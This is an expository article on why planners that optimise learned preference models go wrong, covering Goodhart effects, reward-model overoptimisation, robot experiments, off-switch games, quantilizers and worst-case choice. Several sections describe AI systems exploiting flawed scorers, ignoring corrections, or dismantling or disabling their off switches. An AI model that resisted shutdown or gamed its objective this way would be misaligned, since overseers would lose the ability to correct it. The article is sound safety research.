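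As with prediction errors, the guarantee holds only if $e$ covers every plan the search might choose. Suppose a model rates a million states to within 0.1, except for one state that it overrates by 50. Its average error is still about 0.1, and a plan picked at random would almost never visit the overrated state. But a planner that can reach that state and stay there will do so, because the model overrates every step spent there by 50. Its 20-step plan could be about 1,000 worse than the best plan, instead of 4 worse.

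### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Search selects for overrated plans even when no single error is that large. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. In its simplest example, which *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces, three options are all worth 0. Each option's estimate is right on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who always picks the option with the highest estimate expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. The average disappointment is 0.56 with two options, 1.16 with five and 1.54 with ten.

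Ben-Haim gives a short proof that the curse doesn't depend on these numbers. Let $i$ be the option with the highest estimate $\hat v_i$, and $j$ the option with the highest true value $v_j$. Then

$$\hat v_i-v_i\;\ge\;\hat v_i-v_j\;\ge\;\hat v_j-v_j$$

because $v_j$ is at least as large as $v_i$, and $\hat v_i$ at least as large as $\hat v_j$. The last difference averages zero if the estimates are unbiased, so the average disappointment can't be negative.

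Disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, but more slowly than the original paper suggested. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports that a simulation error had understated the disappointment. If three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, the average disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22, and the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time. If they are worth −3, 0 and 3, the average disappointment falls to 0.07.

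Errors that the estimates share, such as a wrong guess about how much oil a field holds, cause less disappointment on average.

#### A thousand plans

Now let the plans differ in true value, with true values and errors both following a standard normal distribution, independently of each other. A rating is the sum of the two, so it has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$. According to a formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024), the largest of $n$ standard normal draws averages about

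$$\big(0.2069\,\ln\ln n+0.942\big)^4$$

For 1,000 plans this is 3.24, so the best-looking plan is rated $\sqrt2\times3.24\approx4.6$ on average. True value and error contribute equally to the spread of the ratings, so on average each accounts for half of a high rating. The average true value of the best-looking plan is therefore about 2.3.

| Plans compared | Rating of the chosen plan | Its true value | True value of the best plan |
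|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

In this case, more search increases how far the chosen plan falls short of its rating, but it also finds better plans. The planner could remove the shortfall by halving all its ratings, which wouldn't change any of its choices.

The adjustment does change the choice if some ratings are noisier than others. In general, the planner should multiply each rating by $\mathrm{Var}(V)/(\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X))$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is the error. Suppose a familiar plan is rated 3.0, with an error whose standard deviation is 0.5, and a strange plan is rated 3.5, with an error whose standard deviation is 2. The adjusted values are 2.4 and 0.7, so the familiar plan is much better. Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment of this kind. Ben-Haim asks where the decision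 maker would get the probabilities, a fair question when a plan is unlike any that people have judged before.

### Heavy-tailed errors

With normal errors, extremely large mistakes are extremely rare. Search has a very different effect when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $x$. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study how the average true value of plans rated above a threshold changes as the threshold rises, assuming that errors are independent of true values. If the tail of the errors shrinks faster than any exponential and the true values have no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit. If the errors have a somewhat stronger form of heavy tail and the tail of the true values is sufficiently lighter, the average falls back to that of a plan picked at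 random.

For an example, keep the true values standard normal, but let the error exceed $x$ with probability $1/x^2$ for every $x$ above 1. (Every plan is then overrated by at least 1, but that affects them all equally.) For high ratings $r$, the expected true value is roughly $3/r$:

| Rating | Expected true value, normal errors | Expected true value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.3 |
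| 30 | 15 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.03 |

Among 1,000 plans, the largest heavy-tailed error is typically about 38, far larger than any difference in true value. The winning plan is almost always the one with the largest error, and its true value averages about 0.08, compared with 2.3 when errors are normally distributed.

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form, where pushing the measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, where it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure determines which form applies.

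To find out which case is realistic, Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, networks that developers train to predict which answers people prefer. One model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a language model looked roughly normal. The researchers also searched directly for inputs with extreme scores, and the best one scored only 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary text. This is encouraging, but light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed errors. The researchers also expect errors in practice to depend on the true values. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption and find that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when the goal and the discrepancy are both light-tailed. They also give an example with a heavy-tailed discrepancy where too much optimisation is harmful.

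### Goods the planner doesn't count

As long as errors are independent of true values, the top-rated plan is on average at least as good as one picked at random. A planner can do worse than random if it raises its rating by using up something else that people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this case. In the model, people value several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each, but resources are limited. A robot pursues an objective that includes only some of these attributes. If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective is at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could reduce that attribute a little further to increase one that the objective includes.

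Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The system counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose no amount can fall below zero and the site starts out with plenty of diversity and well-being:

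| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | System's objective | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system does what its designers want, but then it goes too far and leaves the site worse than it was at the start. Its figures for revenue and engagement are perfectly accurate throughout, so it wouldn't help to collect more data about them or to shrink the ratings, as one does to correct for the optimizer's curse.

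Driving an attribute to its minimum isn't always a disaster. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that full optimisation pushes true utility below any given level if two conditions hold. The first is that, for any level of utility, the achievable states that are at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, changing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The second is that some uncounted attribute can fall low enough.

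The condition about bounded sets fails if two goods always trade one for one, both in what people value and in what resources allow, because the robot can then convert all of one into the other without loss. The condition holds if, for example, the value of a little more of each good, relative to what people must give up to get it, keeps falling and tends to zero as the good increases. This plausibly describes revenue and well-being.

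People can also intervene before the losses start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a robot improves true utility if it keeps the uncounted attributes exactly as they were. A robot that doesn't waste resources also improves true utility over short periods if people regularly update its objective to count what they currently care about most. On the website, people would have to intervene by the midway point.

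### Early measurements in language models

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) contains the best-known measurements of these effects. The researchers used a large reward model in place of people because human judgements were too expensive. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, had a language model write $n$ answers to each question, and kept the answer that a small reward model rated highest. As $n$ grew, the large reward model's score for the chosen answer rose at first and then fell.

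With $n$ answers to choose from, the scores followed the formula $d(\alpha-\beta d)$, where $d^2=\ln n-(n-1)/n$ measures how far the selection departs from the language model's usual answers. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. If the peak came at $d=1.5$, or about 25 answers, the planner would lose its whole gain at $d=3$, or about 22,000 answers. Independent normal errors can't explain this decline, because under such errors the true score always rises with the rating.

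Bigger reward models and more training data led to better results. Gao and colleagues also compared two language models, one five times larger than the other. The larger model benefited less from the selection, but its score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between apparent and actual scores was nearly the same. So the more capable model didn't exploit the reward model noticeably more, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

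Later work has found the same rise and fall. One such paper, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), notes that reward models favour certain formatting and surface patterns that don't make an answer more correct. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) treats this kind of selection as a search only one step deep, and cites a 2021 result that deeper tree search with learned values can also lower performance.

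Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favourable conclusion because they judge answers by how often they win a pairwise comparison. They prove that well-tuned selection is optimal by this measure under mild conditions. Win rate makes sense for a chatbot, but it counts narrow and enormous wins equally. A plan that is slightly better than the alternative nine times in ten and catastrophic the tenth time would therefore have a high win rate despite its terrible expected utility.

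### Robots that plan against learned preferences

In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) tested planners that have to replan as the world changes, unlike a language model that picks one of several finished answers. Their simulated robots included a two-legged runner (the "cheetah"), a one-legged hopper and an arm that opens a drawer or slides a plate.

Each robot starts from a cloned policy, which it learned by imitating recorded behaviour. At every step, its planner computes what this policy would do over the next 20 actions and creates 256 noisy versions of that plan. A learned scorer rates them. The planner then averages the plans, weighting higher-rated ones more heavily, carries out the first action of the average, and plans again. The temperature setting controls how strongly the planner favours the highest-rated plans. At 3 it favours them only weakly, and at 0.01 it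 gives nearly all the weight to the top-rated plan.

The scorer is a small neural network trained with the Bradley-Terry model on pairs of recorded clips. For the cheetah and the hopper, crowd workers labelled 2,000 pairs, and their labels agreed with the true ranking 73% and 64% of the time, respectively. For the arm, the researchers used a program that gave somewhat noisy labels, and also labelled clips themselves without knowing the true ranking. The planner predicted the results of its actions with the exact simulator, so prediction errors could not explain a failure. The researchers also ran the same planner with the true reward in place of the learned scorer.

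| Task and labels | Cloned policy alone | Perfect scorer, hard search | Learned scorer, gentle search | Learned scorer, hard search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, crowd labels | 412 | 980 | 480 | 262 |
| Hopper, crowd labels | 502 | 396 | 468 | 356 |
| Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | 898 | 1,090 | 707 | 504 |
| Drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 1,090 | 851 | 216 |
| Plate, 500 synthetic labels | 1,111 | 1,139 | 950 | 436 |

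The numbers are true returns, the total reward over a run. With a perfect scorer, harder search more than doubled the cheetah's return compared with the cloned policy, but with the learned scorer it reduced the return from 480 to 262. In the drawer task, which used human labels, the cloned policy and gentle search opened the drawer every time, but hard search opened it in none of 20 runs.

The hopper is a less clear case, because it also did worse under harder search when the scorer was perfect. It tended to fall over after the 20 steps that the planner considered, so the short horizon explains part of that loss.

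Hard search did help on another task, opening a window, where it raised the return from 295 without search to between 375 and 392, however many labels the scorer had. More labels helped on some tasks but not others. With 2,000 synthetic labels, harder search raised the return on the drawer task from 899 to 948 but still cut the return on the plate task from 977 to 319.

Bakshi and Bose tested whether their results depended on their simplifications. Harder search still lowered returns on the cheetah and drawer tasks when the planner had to learn its world model. A scorer that used camera images was about as accurate on held-out pairs as the ordinary one, but hard search with it opened the drawer in only 1 of 10 runs.

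#### Why accuracy on labelled pairs gave no warning

The scorer trained on human labels ranked 97% of held-out pairs correctly, more than any other scorer in the study. The clips in these pairs showed varied behaviour, whereas the planner had to rank 256 slightly different versions of one plan. A scorer can reliably distinguish success from failure and still be unable to tell which of two similar movements is better.

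A scorer's accuracy on held-out pairs was unrelated to how well it ranked the planner's own proposals. The drawer scorer with 500 synthetic labels got 88% of held-out pairs right, but its ratings of the proposals had a correlation of only 0.07 with their true returns. The hopper scorer had a correlation of only 0.08 per step on the labelled data, but 0.66 on the proposals.

The human labels agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs that the labeller decided. But the labeller couldn't decide 55 of the 300 pairs, so the scorer had no information about these close calls, which seem to have been the important ones. When the researchers ordered all 300 pairs by true return, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. It did equally well when they dropped 55 pairs at random. When they kept only the pairs that the labeller had decided, all in the correct order, it never opened the drawer.

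The arm failed differently with each kind of label. With synthetic labels, it moved to a corner that the recordings had never covered but the scorer rated highly. With human labels, it pulled about 10 cm short of the handle. Bakshi and Bose suggest, but haven't proved, that the arm was pursuing plans that looked good only until it replanned, which would be the optimizer's curse repeated at every step.

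### How hard should a planner search?

The same paper derives a limit on how much a planner can lose by trusting its scorer. Let $w_i$ be the weight of plan $i$ compared with an equal share, so that $w_i=1$ for every plan if the planner doesn't search at all. Its distance from not searching is

$$s=\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w_i-1)^2}$$

Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the scorer's error across the $N$ proposals. Then

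$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\;\text{apparent gain}-\sigma s$$

where both gains are relative to the average proposal. The difference between the two gains is the average of $(w_i-1)$ times the scorer's error on plan $i$, measured from its mean error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this can't exceed the product of the two spreads. The limit is reached when the scorer overrates each plan in proportion to the extra weight that the planner gives it.

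For an illustration, take 256 proposals whose ratings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and an error spread of 0.5:

| Where the planner puts its weight | Apparent gain | Distance $s$ | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally on all 256 plans | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equally on the best 128 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Equally on the best 64 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Equally on the best 16 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
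| On the single best plan | 2.8 | 16.0 | −5.2 |

The guarantee is best with moderate search. Bakshi and Bose prove which weights maximise it. The planner should ignore plans below some cutoff $c$ and weight the others by how far they exceed it, so that $w_i=\max(0,(\hat J_i-c)/\lambda)$, where $\hat J_i$ is the rating and $\lambda$ the temperature. It should lower the temperature until $\lambda s=\sigma$ and then stop. In the illustration, this guarantees a gain of about 0.5. If the error spread is at least as large as the spread of the ratings, no weighting guarantees any gain, and the planner shouldn't search. (Quantilizers, which choose at random from a top fraction of options, limit search in a similar spirit.)

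A guarantee against the worst possible errors is cautious by design. If errors were independent and normal, choosing the single best plan would work best on average. The researchers compared the approaches at 2,042 states from their experiments, and with the true error spread, their rule did not lose at any of them. Hard search gained more on average in ten of thirteen settings, but in its worst state it lost between 1.6 and 8 standard deviations. A robot that replans 150 times has many chances to reach such a state.

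#### Estimating the error spread

A planner can only estimate the spread of its scorer's errors. Training several scorers and measuring how much they disagree underestimated the spread by a factor of up to 2.8, because scorers trained on the same labels make the same mistakes.

Bakshi and Bose instead take 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals and have a person rank each pair. If the scorer's ranking matches the person's on a share $q$ of the pairs, the correlation between its ratings and the true returns is roughly $\sin(\pi(q-\tfrac12))$, assuming normal distributions. Matching on 83 pairs gives a correlation of about 0.86, which implies that the errors have about half the spread of the ratings, as in the illustration. If 50 or fewer pairs match, the planner doesn't search.

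They compared this calibrated rule with other fixes:

| Method | Cheetah | Hopper | Drawer, synthetic | Drawer, human | Plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard search without a fix | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| Cautious ensemble | 295 | 374 | 801 | 261 | 406 |
| Automatic temperature | 521 | 569 | 650 | 262 | 662 |
| Calibrated rule | 357 | 539 | 840 | 852 | 959 |
| Cloned policy alone | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |

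The cautious ensemble uses five scorers and subtracts their disagreement from their average rating. It worked on the drawer task with synthetic labels, where the arm moved into places that the scorers disagreed about, but it failed with human labels. The automatic temperature did best on the cheetah and hopper tasks.

Only the calibrated rule succeeded in every run on the drawer and plate tasks. But it never beat the cloned policy on those tasks, and with the human labels it did not search at all. It avoided most of the harm from planning but missed the benefit that planning with a perfect scorer would have provided. It also lost some of the gain from ordinary search on the window task.

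Better labels helped more. When the researchers used half of their 500 labels on clips of the planner's own behaviour, hard search on the drawer scored 834 instead of 504. Adding the cautious ensemble raised the score to 975, which is better than the cloned policy's.

The main results for the calibrated rule relied on an oracle, a program that ranked the 100 pairs by their true returns. When one of the researchers ranked the pairs instead, and the scorer had learned from the same person's labels, the rule relied too heavily on the scorer and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other researcher's rankings, it opened the drawer in all 10. Both researchers called about 70% of the pairs a tie, and correcting for this raised the first researcher's result to 10 out of 10. An independent judge can therefore expose a scorer's mistakes, except those the judge shares.

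### From simulated robots to a superintelligence

The inequality behind the rule holds for any planner, however intelligent, that weighs a list of candidate plans. But the size of the robots' losses doesn't generalize to other planners. Bakshi and Bose used small networks and simulated tasks, they provided all the human labels for the arm themselves, and most results are averages of ten runs.

A superintelligence would presumably have a much better preference model, but it would also compare many more plans. Which matters more depends on the tails of the model's errors. With normally distributed errors a tenth as large as the differences in true value, a planner that picks the best-looking of a million plans gets 99% of the value of the best one. With the heavy-tailed errors from the earlier example, the largest error grows with the square root of the number of plans, so it would stay the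 same if the model's errors became ten times smaller and the planner compared a hundred times as many plans. Robot experiments can't settle which kind of error a superintelligence would face, and the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested only had to rate short pieces of text.

The researchers also knew the true return of every robot run, so they could tell whether the scorer or the planner had failed. Nobody has a perfect scorer for a plan to reorganise a town's health service. The calibrated rule needs people who can rank the planner's own proposals, and two people who knew the task well couldn't choose the better plan in most pairs of plans for opening a drawer. People would probably find it even harder to rank the plans of a system that far exceeds them at planning, unless it could explain the differences in terms they can judge.

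## How a planner can allow for being wrong about preferences

A planner that knows its preference model may be wrong can check with someone before it acts. Suppose people would rate an action at +10 with probability 0.7 and at −20 with probability 0.3, and doing nothing is worth 0. Acting immediately has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If the planner asks first and acts only when the answer is yes, and asking reduces the value by 0.5, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.5 = 6.5.

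Like a computation, a question is valuable only if the answer could change the choice. If the action is good with probability $p$, does harm $L$ when it is bad, and asking costs $c$, then asking is better than acting whenever

$$(1-p)\,L>c$$

In the example, asking is worth more than acting as long as $p$ is below 0.975. A planner that is 99% sure values acting at 9.7 and asking at 9.4, so it acts without asking. That is the right choice if its confidence is justified. But if the true probability is 0.7, acting is worth only 1 and asking is worth 6.5, so the planner gives up 5.5 in expected value without any sign that something is wrong.

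*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that uncertainty about rewards makes no difference to a planner that can't learn more about them. Such a planner can replace all the reward functions it considers possible with their average and behave exactly the same way. Here the average is 1, so it would simply act.

### Assistance games

An assistance game is a formal model of a planner that learns what a person wants while it helps them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines it as a Markov decision process with two players, a human and a robot, who receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter $\theta$, which only the human can observe. The robot is therefore rewarded for achieving what the human wants, but has to work out what that is. Finding the best pair of policies reduces to solving a partially observable Markov decision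 process, so the robot can keep a belief about $\theta$ and update it as the human acts.

In an assistance game, the person can choose actions to teach the robot what they want, whereas in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning they behave as if nobody were watching. For example, someone who wants pancakes might take out the maple syrup first, although they need it last, because flour and eggs could also be for a cake. The robot can infer more from the syrup if it knows the person chose it as a hint.

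These games are hard to solve. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) reports that planning over beliefs is still too slow to run while the robot is working, even with a method exponentially faster than the obvious one. It describes a shortcut that gives exact solutions when a single step can resolve the robot's uncertainty. Earlier experiments used small grid worlds with about ten possible goals or fewer, whereas *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes work on a game with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

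*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a human and an assistant who play repeatedly and both learn. Its algorithms are efficient and approach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best value in the long run. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP equals NP, which most complexity theorists doubt. (RP is a class of problems that fast randomised algorithms can solve.)

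### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a very small assistance game to study whether a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off. Switching the robot off is worth 0.

If the person never makes a mistake, waiting is at least as good as anything else the robot can do. The person allows the action when it is good and prevents it when it is bad, so the robot gets the better result either way. The advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option is

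$$\Delta=\min\big\{\mathbb E[U\mid U>0]\Pr(U>0),\;\;\mathbb E[-U\mid U<0]\Pr(U<0)\big\}$$

where $U$ is the utility of the action. In the example this is the smaller of 7 and 6, so the robot is better off by 6 if it leaves the switch alone. The advantage depends on a link between the person's decision and the utility of the action. If lightning might switch the robot off instead, waiting would only mix the results of acting and being off, and would never be better than both.

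People do make mistakes, however. Suppose the person is noisily rational and allows the good action 73% of the time and the bad one 12% of the time:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting, with a perfect person | Waiting, with a noisy person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 4.4 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 7.2 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 7.3 |

The robot waits for the noisy person at 70% confidence but not at 99%. When the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that

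$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb E[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person allows an action with utility $U$, $\pi'(U)$ is how quickly that probability rises with utility, and $C$ is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is worthwhile when the robot is very uncertain and the person's decisions closely follow the utility. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

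The robot is sometimes right to ignore its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it is supposed to do, and the toddler can't judge whether the car is doing it.

A designer could make the robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants so that it defers more often, but this makes it less useful. In the example, a planner that is rightly 99% sure but must act as if it were 97% sure would ask every time and get 9.4 instead of 9.7. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from, so a planner with an enormous number of options would lose more.

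### When the planner's prior is wrong

The off-switch theorem assumes that the robot's beliefs about utility are correct given its evidence. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes what can happen when they aren't. In its example game, $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A risky action is worth 2 if $\theta$ is 0 and −50 if $\theta$ is 1, while a safe action is worth 1. One system in ten has a sign error in its reward function, so it rates the risky action at 54 when $\theta$ is 1.

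The faulty system is just as uncertain about $\theta$ as a sound one, and it updates on what people tell it. But it calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so nothing a person says about $\theta$ can change its choice. This disaster happens in 5% of games and contributes −2.5 to the expected value. The other 95% can't contribute more than 1.9, so the game has a negative expected value however well the human plays.

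Carey then tries several ways to add an off switch:

| Design | Expected value if the human plays well |
|---|---|
| The system decides whether to obey the switch | Negative |
| The system has to obey the switch | 0.9 |
| It has to obey, but can avoid the situation where the switch works | Negative |
| As above, with a large reward for shutting down | 0 |
| As above, with a shutdown reward equal to what it expects from continuing, if avoiding the switch is slightly costly | Positive |
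| The same, if avoiding the switch is slightly profitable | Negative |

If the reward for shutting down is large, even a system with correct preferences shuts down and achieves nothing. Setting the reward equal to the value of continuing is meant to make the system indifferent to the switch, but then a tiny side benefit is enough to change what it does. For example, it might dismantle the switch to use the parts for something else.

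One reply is that the faulty system should have allowed for a sign error in its reward function. Suppose it gave this a probability of 10% and thought that people give a random instruction 1% of the time. An order to shut down would be very surprising if the reward function were correct, so it would raise the probability of a sign error to about 92%. Continuing would then be worth about −43, so the system would obey.

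A planner can allow only for errors its designer thought to include. Carey argues that a system would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. A system that allows for some kinds of error can still ignore corrections for others. Carey prefers a shutdown mechanism that depends on one small, verified piece of code, although his examples show that a planner may have reasons to avoid such a mechanism.

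### When the planner thinks it has learned enough

A planner might also stop deferring because it has learned a lot. This is called the problem of fully updated deference, after an entry on the alignment wiki Arbital cited in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024). In the off-switch game, the advantage of deferring to the person shrinks to zero as the robot becomes certain. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, deferring becomes a disadvantage while the robot is still uncertain.

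The robot may also have other ways to learn what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it could disable its switch, learn from another source, and then decide for itself. If that source were always right and using it had no downside, this would be worth 7 in the example, compared with 4.4 for waiting for the person, who sometimes makes mistakes. So a planner that is very uncertain about what people want can still prefer not to let them decide.

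Defenders of the approach can reply that if a planner has really learned what people want, it does no harm by acting on it. People may also know facts about the world that the planner doesn't, which gives it a reason to listen to them even if it knows their preferences exactly.

A planner should defer to people longest on the most dangerous actions. By the formula at the start of this section, a planner that could do harm of 20,000 should accept a loss of 0.5 to ask first unless it thinks the probability of harm is below 0.0025%. It would also defer for longer if people's preferences keep changing, because it would need to keep learning about them.

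These replies are reasonable for a planner whose confidence matches its evidence, but they don't help with Carey's faulty system, which can grow more certain of something false. A superintelligence would presumably learn faster than people and find their answers less informative over time, so its willingness to defer would increasingly depend on whether its original assumptions were right.

### Quantilizers

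Another approach is to limit how hard the planner pursues its ratings. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed such a design, called a quantilizer, in 2015. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem it is meant to address with the example of a system that is told to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash.

A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of plans, such as the plans human traders would produce and the probability of each. It ranks the plans by utility, keeps the highest-ranked ones that together make up a fraction $q$ of the probability, and chooses among them at random in proportion to their original probabilities. With $q=0.1$, it chooses as the traders would in the tenth of cases where they produce the plans it rates highest.

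This gives a limit on harm that the ratings leave out. Let $D(a)$ be the probability of plan $a$ in the base distribution and $Q(a)$ its probability under the quantilizer. Discarding the other plans multiplies the probability of each remaining one by at most $1/q$. So for any cost $c(a)$ that is never negative,

$$\mathbb E_Q[c]=\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac1q\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)=\frac{\mathbb E_D[c]}{q}$$

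The designer doesn't need to know what the harm is. If one human plan in a million would cause a crash, a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing such a plan. An ordinary maximiser has no such limit, because the plan with the highest rating could be one that causes a crash.

The price of this protection is performance. Suppose the ratings of the base plans follow a standard normal distribution and the plans have an average hidden cost of 0.05:

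| Fraction kept | Average rating | Largest possible hidden cost | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| 1/2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 1/10 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 1/100 | 2.7 | 5 | −2.3 |
| 1/1,000 | 3.4 | 50 | −46.6 |

The quantilizer's guarantee is best when it keeps about a tenth of the plans. The calibrated search rule for robots also stopped short of the hardest search. But the best of a million such plans would have a rating of about 4.9, and the quantilizer gives up most of that rating. A superintelligence limited to the better plans of ordinary traders would make little use of its abilities.

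#### When the guarantee holds

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, asks which strategy has the best worst-case guarantee when the objective omits part of the true reward. He assumes the omitted part is not too bad on average across human demonstrations. Some quantilizer gives the best guarantee if there is an upper limit on how good the omitted part can be, but if there is only a lower limit, either full optimisation or plain imitation is best.

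If the value of the missing part has no limit in either direction, only imitation has any guarantee. Suppose people choose two actions equally often, and the missing part is worth a million for one and minus a million for the other. The missing part averages zero across their choices, so the demonstrations look harmless. But a planner that shifts just one percentage point of probability towards the bad action loses 20,000 on average. This is a problem for ambitious plans, whose side effects could be enormously good or bad.

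Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, keeping between half and a hundredth of the demonstrations. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to move forward, but its objective rewarded leaning forward. In another, a pinball player could raise its score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want. In the third, a car was supposed to reach a finish line but earned reward for being far to the right.

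Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the flawed objective in all three tasks, and the quantilizers got better true results than it did. Keeping the top hundredth of the demonstrations was substantially better than simple imitation for the hopper, but quantilizers were somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. The theorem gave a guarantee only for pinball, so it didn't predict where the method would help most. The quantilizers also had to learn from limited samples of human play, which adds errors that the theorem doesn't account for.

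#### Plans with many steps

The protection can disappear if the planner quantilizes each step separately. With $q=0.1$ at each of ten steps, a sequence of actions can become up to 10¹⁰ times more likely than in the base distribution, and so can a disaster that needs all ten steps. If the planner instead quantilizes once over complete policies, the factor is at most 10. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequential decisions under an assumption about the independence of costs, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm.

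*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises two other concerns. Lowering $q$ improves performance but increases risk, and performance may keep improving until a sudden failure, so it is tempting for an operator to lower $q$ too far. A quantilizer also has no particular reason to build successors that are quantilizers. If it chooses a plan to write a better planner, the limit on its own choice does not restrict how hard the new planner will search.

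### Choosing for the worst case

A planner that can't decide which of several utility functions is right could rate each plan by the least favourable one. Suppose a town's planner has three candidates, and sets the value of doing nothing to zero in each:

| Plan | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorganise the whole health service | 100 | 60 | −80 | 26.7 | −80 |
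| Extend the clinic's hours | 20 | 15 | 5 | 13.3 | 5 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the planner considers the candidates equally likely, it maximises expected utility by reorganising the health service. Under the worst-case rule, it chooses longer hours instead, which will make the town better off by at least 5 as long as one of the three candidates is the true utility. The planner doesn't need to know how likely each candidate is to apply this rule, so being 99% sure of one when it should be 70% sure does no harm.

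Adding a fourth candidate that rates longer hours at −1, because the staff would lose their evenings, makes the planner do nothing, even if the other three candidates are far more plausible. A longer list makes this outcome more likely. If each of 500 candidates independently had a 1% chance of rating a given plan negatively, the chance that none of them did would be less than 1%. A short list reduces this risk but may omit the true utility, in which case the guarantee no longer holds.

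Doing nothing isn't always safe, although *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes avoiding all action as safe but useless, at the opposite extreme from aggressively maximising expected utility. If a dam is about to fail, a planner that assigns inaction zero utility may reject every repair that has negative utility under one candidate set of preferences. The scale of the utilities also matters, because doubling all of them for one candidate can change which plan has the best worst case.

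A planner could use the disagreement to decide what to ask. In the town, the fourth candidate differs from the others about the value of staff evenings, and someone could probably settle that question with one conversation.

### Short horizons with approval

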